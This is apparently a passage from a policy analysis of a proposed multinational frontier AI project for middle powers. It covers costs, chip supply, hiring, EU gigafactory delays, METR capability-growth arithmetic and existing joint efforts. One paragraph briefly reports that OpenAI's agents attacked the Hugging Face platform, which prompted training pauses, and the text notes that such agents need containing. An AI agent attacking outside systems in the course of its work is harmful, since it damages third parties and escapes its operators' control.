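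It is much less likely that governments would provide the money in the first place. Brookings thinks that even an effort focused on industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. The EU needs unanimity to change its long-term budget, and in 2028 it is due to start repaying what it borrowed after the pandemic. Leicht himself doubts that governments will pay for his plan. He recommends it only if frontier AI proves decisive and the United States proves an unreliable supplier. For now, he prefers negotiating access to American models.

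### Chips

A joint project may be able to buy chips, because American manufacturers want more customers. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to help European data centres get hardware. The letters concern the AI gigafactories, up to seven large computing sites that the EU wants companies to build with public support.

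Leicht's project would need many more chips than the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require the equivalent of at least 75,000 H100s, an older NVIDIA chip, for a medium-sized gigafactory and 100,000 for a large one. Four medium-sized sites and three large ones would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s in total. If a Blackwell-class chip is equivalent to two H100s, Leicht's 3 million chips would equal 6 million H100s, ten times the gigafactories' total.

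The United States could also stop the sales. Leicht points out that export controls on chips would be easy to enforce because so much of the supply goes through one American company. He proposes a "coercion shield", in which the project's members would respond to a cutoff by withholding products that American chipmakers need, such as circuit-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML. NVIDIA would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue.

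Brookings also notes that the dependence is mutual, but opposes using it as a threat because this would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. The threat may also be weak. It would be more effective if it included memory chips from East Asia, but Leicht considers South Korea and Japan unlikely to join. American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries produce with American technology.

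Leicht hopes that the Americans will tolerate the project because they do not expect it to succeed. They might at first, but Washington would have more reason to intervene once the project had a good model, and by then its members would have spent much of their money. Buying chips early would reduce this risk, although the project would still need newer ones to stay competitive.

### Researchers

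*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It suggests that many would welcome an alternative to companies that develop AI behind closed doors.

However, the count includes people who grew up elsewhere but now work for American companies, so it measures how many might be persuaded to move, not how many are already available. Citations are also a poor guide to who can train a frontier model, since laboratories keep much of the necessary knowledge secret. Leicht therefore wants to hire mostly people who have worked at the leading laboratories and would bring some of their methods with them. He thinks this will become harder as laboratories share less information internally.

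Leicht proposes recruiting about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff. The 3,000 would cost $40 billion over four years, or about $3.3 million each per year, because the project could not offer them shares that might become very valuable. Parliaments might find these salaries hard to defend. Leicht also budgets $10 billion for the senior researchers, but at the plan's $5–8 million a year each, they would earn at most $4.8 billion over four years.

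Leicht would distribute the founders "across participating nationalities" and the offices across several cities. This is a mild form of work-share, and it carries the same risk that ITER took when it let nationality influence senior appointments. With only seven founders, choosing even one because of their nationality could matter a great deal.

A newer difficulty is that AI agents now do much of the routine work of AI research. Leicht reports that Anthropic limits the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones. Until the project had good coding agents of its own, its researchers might be less productive than they would be at an American laboratory.

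### The gigafactories and the speed of decisions

A well-designed project could make most technical decisions quickly. Leicht proposes managing it like a private company, with a senior official in each member government to deal with political problems. He cites Germany, which built liquefied gas import terminals within ten months in 2022, as an example of what governments can do under pressure, although that effort involved only one country and familiar technology.

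The EU's gigafactories are a better test of how quickly several governments can agree on AI infrastructure. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced them in February 2025. By June, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*, companies and public bodies had submitted 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. The schedule then slipped repeatedly (see table).

| Step | Earlier plan | Outcome or latest plan |
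|---|---|---|
| Call for tenders | February 2026 or later | 30 July 2026 |
| Deadline for large sites | 12 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Deadline for medium-sized sites | 12 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| Choice of winners | End of 2025 | Early 2027 |
| Start of operation | 2027 | About 18 months after the choice, so the second half of 2028 |

On the current schedule, the first EU AI gigafactory will begin operating about three and a half years after the announcement, if there are no further delays. The latest deadlines come from EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), and the 18 months from its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). However, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives a deadline of 30 December for large sites.

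The funding rules include an element of work-share. According to EuroHPC JU, each government promises money only for a site on its own territory and owes nothing if no site there wins. Its contribution must at least match the EU's, which can be up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. EuroHPC expects the seven gigafactories to be in at least seven countries, although governments do not help judge the bids.

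These rules directly caused some of the delay. EuroHPC JU says it moved the deadline for medium-sized sites from 3 December to 4 February so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and commit their money. According to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the delay very regrettable but said governments had asked for it. A single fund that already held the money would not have needed the extension.

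But that extension accounts for only two months. The EU also had to change EuroHPC's legal powers, which it did in January 2026, and sign a joint purchasing agreement with 18 governments. Virkkunen said the Commission had expected four or five proposals, so it also had to help a much larger group of applicants form consortia. When the first deadline moved in October, Infobae's sources said nobody had submitted a bid. The lack of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders often wait until the last few days.

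Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing the news site Reporter, says that some bidders worry that too few customers will want to train their own models. The tender requires an equal split of capacity between training and inference, whereas industry experts put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for inference. Only €1 billion of the EU's promised €5 billion is available now, and most of the rest depends on a budget that governments have not yet agreed. These problems would remain even if the EU picked every site on merit.

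At least one bidder wants to spread a gigafactory across borders. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a planned network of sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, which would draw on several sources of clean electricity. Under the tender rules, a cross-border project may have one site per country, and at least one must be large enough to count as a gigafactory on its own, which stops governments from splitting a project into sites that are all below gigafactory size.

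A project to build one frontier model could move faster than the gigafactories, which are seven separate businesses that will rent out computers. But its members would still have to agree on sites and payments, and the sums would be larger. European supercomputers have also run late. The OECD article expected France's Alice Recoque in 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives 2027.

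### What a delay would cost

The American research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its usual measure is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

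If the length doubles every *T* months, then over a delay of *d* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*d*/*T*).

If the length of the tasks that the best models can do doubles every four months, a model one year behind can do tasks 1/8 as long (2³ = 8), and a model two years behind can do tasks 1/64 as long (2⁶ = 64). Suppose the best models can do 16-hour tasks. A model one year behind can then do two-hour tasks, and a model two years behind can do 15-minute tasks.

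| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | About 290 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |

The range is wide because small differences in the doubling time compound. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, and the best models reached that level in spring 2026. In March it corrected its method, which reduced the results for recent models by up to 20%. Its tasks come mostly from software and related research. A model that succeeds half the time may not be reliable enough for many jobs, and one that can do tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as useful.

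The table shows how far behind a late project would be if it released the model it had originally planned. The gap could be smaller if the project used the extra time to install newer chips and adopt methods that others had published. If it kept improving at the same rate as its rivals, it would stay the same number of months behind them. But the gap could widen if the leading laboratories' models sped up their research.

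Leicht thinks his project might release a frontier model two years after it starts. The A400M took 60% longer than planned. If the AI project overran by the same proportion, it would be about 14 months late, and the frontier would have moved by a factor of 12. Many single-country projects are just as late, but American laboratories already have working data centres and teams that have trained several generations of models.

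A delay also reduces what the members' money can achieve against their competitors. American companies announced more than $300 billion in AI investments in 2025, according to the OECD article, and Brookings expects $700 billion in capital spending from five companies in 2026. These figures do not cover the same spending, but if American spending doubled in a year, a joint project with a fixed budget that started a year late would be half as large relative to its rivals, the same loss as from a 100% work-share premium.

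The members of a joint AI project should therefore be willing to spend quite a lot of money to save time. Giving a country a data centre in an expensive location might be sensible if the alternative is another year of negotiations. By the same reasoning, they should reject even an inexpensive concession if it gives several governments a veto over technical changes.

American laboratories also lost some time in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models after more incidents, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

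Such pauses help a rival only a little. If every leading laboratory stopped making progress for a month, a project that kept going would gain one month, or a factor of about 1.2 at a four-month doubling time. Laboratories can also continue other research during a pause. A joint project with equally capable agents would also have to contain them, and might stop for longer if several governments had to agree that restarting was safe.

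### Whether members would stay

Leicht expects governments to be most tempted to leave the project in the first two years, when they have spent a great deal and still have no frontier model. He would make them irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance. Each would also own part of the laboratory and lose its investment if it left early. If the project succeeded, members could sell some of their shares.

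Work-share could also help keep members in the project, since a government that left would have to explain to its voters why local jobs were disappearing. The ITER Agreement has kept seven different members together, including Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. However, no outside power has offered ITER's members an alternative fusion reactor in return for leaving.

Leicht suggests that the United States might offer a country large data centres and an exemption from export controls, and he doubts that Britain would refuse. He considers the EU, Canada and Australia the project's most likely founders. Even within the EU, governments disagree about how closely to work with Washington. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, which the EU joined in June 2026.

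Washington may also discourage countries from starting a joint project. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter stating that members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The immediate target seems to have been a Chinese organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording is broad enough to cover an independent project by middle powers. It is unclear whether the United States sent the letter.

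The damage from a member's departure would depend on what it supplied. If a member that pays a fifth of a four-year budget in equal instalments leaves halfway through, the project loses 10% of its planned money. A member that hosts a data centre might also keep the building and try to keep the chips. If the member hosts the main laboratory, the whole project could stop. These risks are a good reason for the project itself to own the chips and to put the laboratory in a country that is unlikely to leave.

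### Joint efforts already under way

Existing projects show that organisations in different countries can work together on AI models, but none has the money for Leicht's plan.

OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres. It has three years and €37.4 million to build open language models for European languages. The budget would cover about one day of Anthropic's lease from xAI. This comparison slightly understates OpenEuroLLM's resources because it can also use public supercomputers, but it could not pay for a frontier training run.

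The Commission announced a separate Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 to bring together Europe's leading companies and researchers. Leicht argues that this initiative and the gigafactories were good ideas, but that the Commission weakened them until they were no longer ambitious. The gigafactory figures partly support him. The EU first spoke of €20 billion for them, but by July 2026 the public offer was at most €10 billion, about half of it from the EU. The Commission still hopes private money will bring the total to €30 billion.

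Project Tapestry is closer to a worldwide consortium. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions that IBM and Meta founded, wants members to contribute data, computers and staff to a shared model, then adapt it to their own needs. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports that about 30 people at a planning workshop in Paris in May agreed on an initial technical design and started work on training across several sites. It gives no budget and does not announce a model.

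Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has made more progress by merging with Aleph Alpha of Germany. Goldman's *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (2026) reported the plan in April. By 16 September the companies had signed a final agreement, though regulators still had to approve it. According to Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*, the merged company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research office in Heidelberg. This looks like a division of work between countries, which the companies could agree on without asking several parliaments for money.

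The merged company is not trying to match the best American models in everything. Aleph Alpha had already given up developing frontier models, and Cohere sells mainly to businesses and governments that want to run AI on their own computers. Cohere had annual recurring revenue of $240 million in 2025. In October, Cohere (2026) announced that it was raising up to C$7 billion (roughly US$5 billion) from investors led by the German retailer Schwarz Group and including the Canadian government. That would be a record for a Canadian technology company, but it is 1% of Leicht's budget.

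| Effort | Partners | Money | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | 20 European organisations | €37.4 million | Partway through a three-year programme |
| EU AI gigafactories | EU, 18 governments and private consortia | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Bidding still open |
| Project Tapestry | AI Alliance and its partners | Not announced | Early design work |
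| Cohere and Aleph Alpha | Canadian and German companies | Up to C$7 billion sought | Merger agreed, fundraising under way |

These companies are also becoming more expensive for a joint project to buy. Leicht thought an acquisition budget of $25 billion would buy about half of the middle powers' AI industry. By autumn, Cohere was seeking a valuation of C$35.7 billion (about US$25 billion) and investors had valued the French company Mistral at more than €21 billion, so that budget would now buy roughly one of the two.

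### Whether second place is useful

A joint project might be worth having even if it never led. A "fast follower" tries to stay a few months behind the best models at a much lower cost. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a model six months behind can do tasks about a third as long as the leader's. That could still be good enough for most offices and public services. The OECD article argues that reliability and trust may matter more to some governments than matching every frontier result.

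Leicht rejects the fast-follower strategy as an answer to American restrictions. He argues that if the United States keeps the best models to itself, a weaker one gives little protection, and followers will find it harder to copy models they cannot see. If the United States continues to sell access, countries can buy the better model. He accepts, however, that followers can weaken American companies' bargaining position and let users train a model on private data.

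His argument works best for the two extremes, but there are cases in between. The United States, for example, restricted Fable 5 in June and later lifted the order. A country that faces occasional interruptions could import the best model most of the time and keep a weaker one for emergencies. This backup would cost far less than $500 billion, though it would not protect the country against a hostile power with much better AI.

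The AI Alliance argues that people will not use weaker models much if better ones are available. Governments could require their own departments to use the joint model, but private companies would lose money if they had to use an inferior product. A backup model therefore needs steady public funding and enough regular users to keep it working well.

### Open models as an alternative

A country may not need to train a backup model. Anyone can download models close to the frontier from Chinese companies, and Brookings says this weakens the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. Once a country has downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it, though the country still needs chips to run it.

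The protection would not last if Chinese companies stopped publishing, because the latest download would fall behind as fast as any other old model. Goldman notes that users outside China also worry about bias towards the Chinese government's views, and regulators may not accept Chinese technology in a power grid or hospital. Middle powers could retrain an open model to fix some of these problems, but hidden faults might be hard to find.

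Brookings recommends that middle powers use open models where it is safe, and spend their own money on industrial AI for critical services. Japan's Noetra, for example, is developing models for robots with investment from 44 companies and organisations. It depends on American hardware, as it plans to use about 27,500 NVIDIA chips, but its models do not have to beat the best general-purpose models to be useful. A multinational project of this kind could divide the work by industry, with each country collecting data from its existing factories.

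### A project that includes the United States

The chip problem would largely disappear if the United States were a member, as in Forethought's proposal. The project could also hire an existing American laboratory instead of building a new one, and would be unlikely to run short of money. Its main competitors would be China and any American companies that stayed outside.

Slow decisions would then do less harm, because the project would start at the frontier instead of trying to catch up. If all the leading American laboratories took part, the project could even move more slowly for safety, though China might then get closer. The other members would have little power to demand an equal share of the work, like Intelsat's members in the 1960s, so the work-share premium might be small.

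The United States would have less reason to join than the other members. Its companies already lead, and under Forethought's plan it would have to share control of the resulting model. In Leicht's view, Washington did not seriously consider the effect on its allies when it restricted Fable 5. Those allies would want firm guarantees that the United States could not cut them off from the joint model too, and it may be unwilling to give them.
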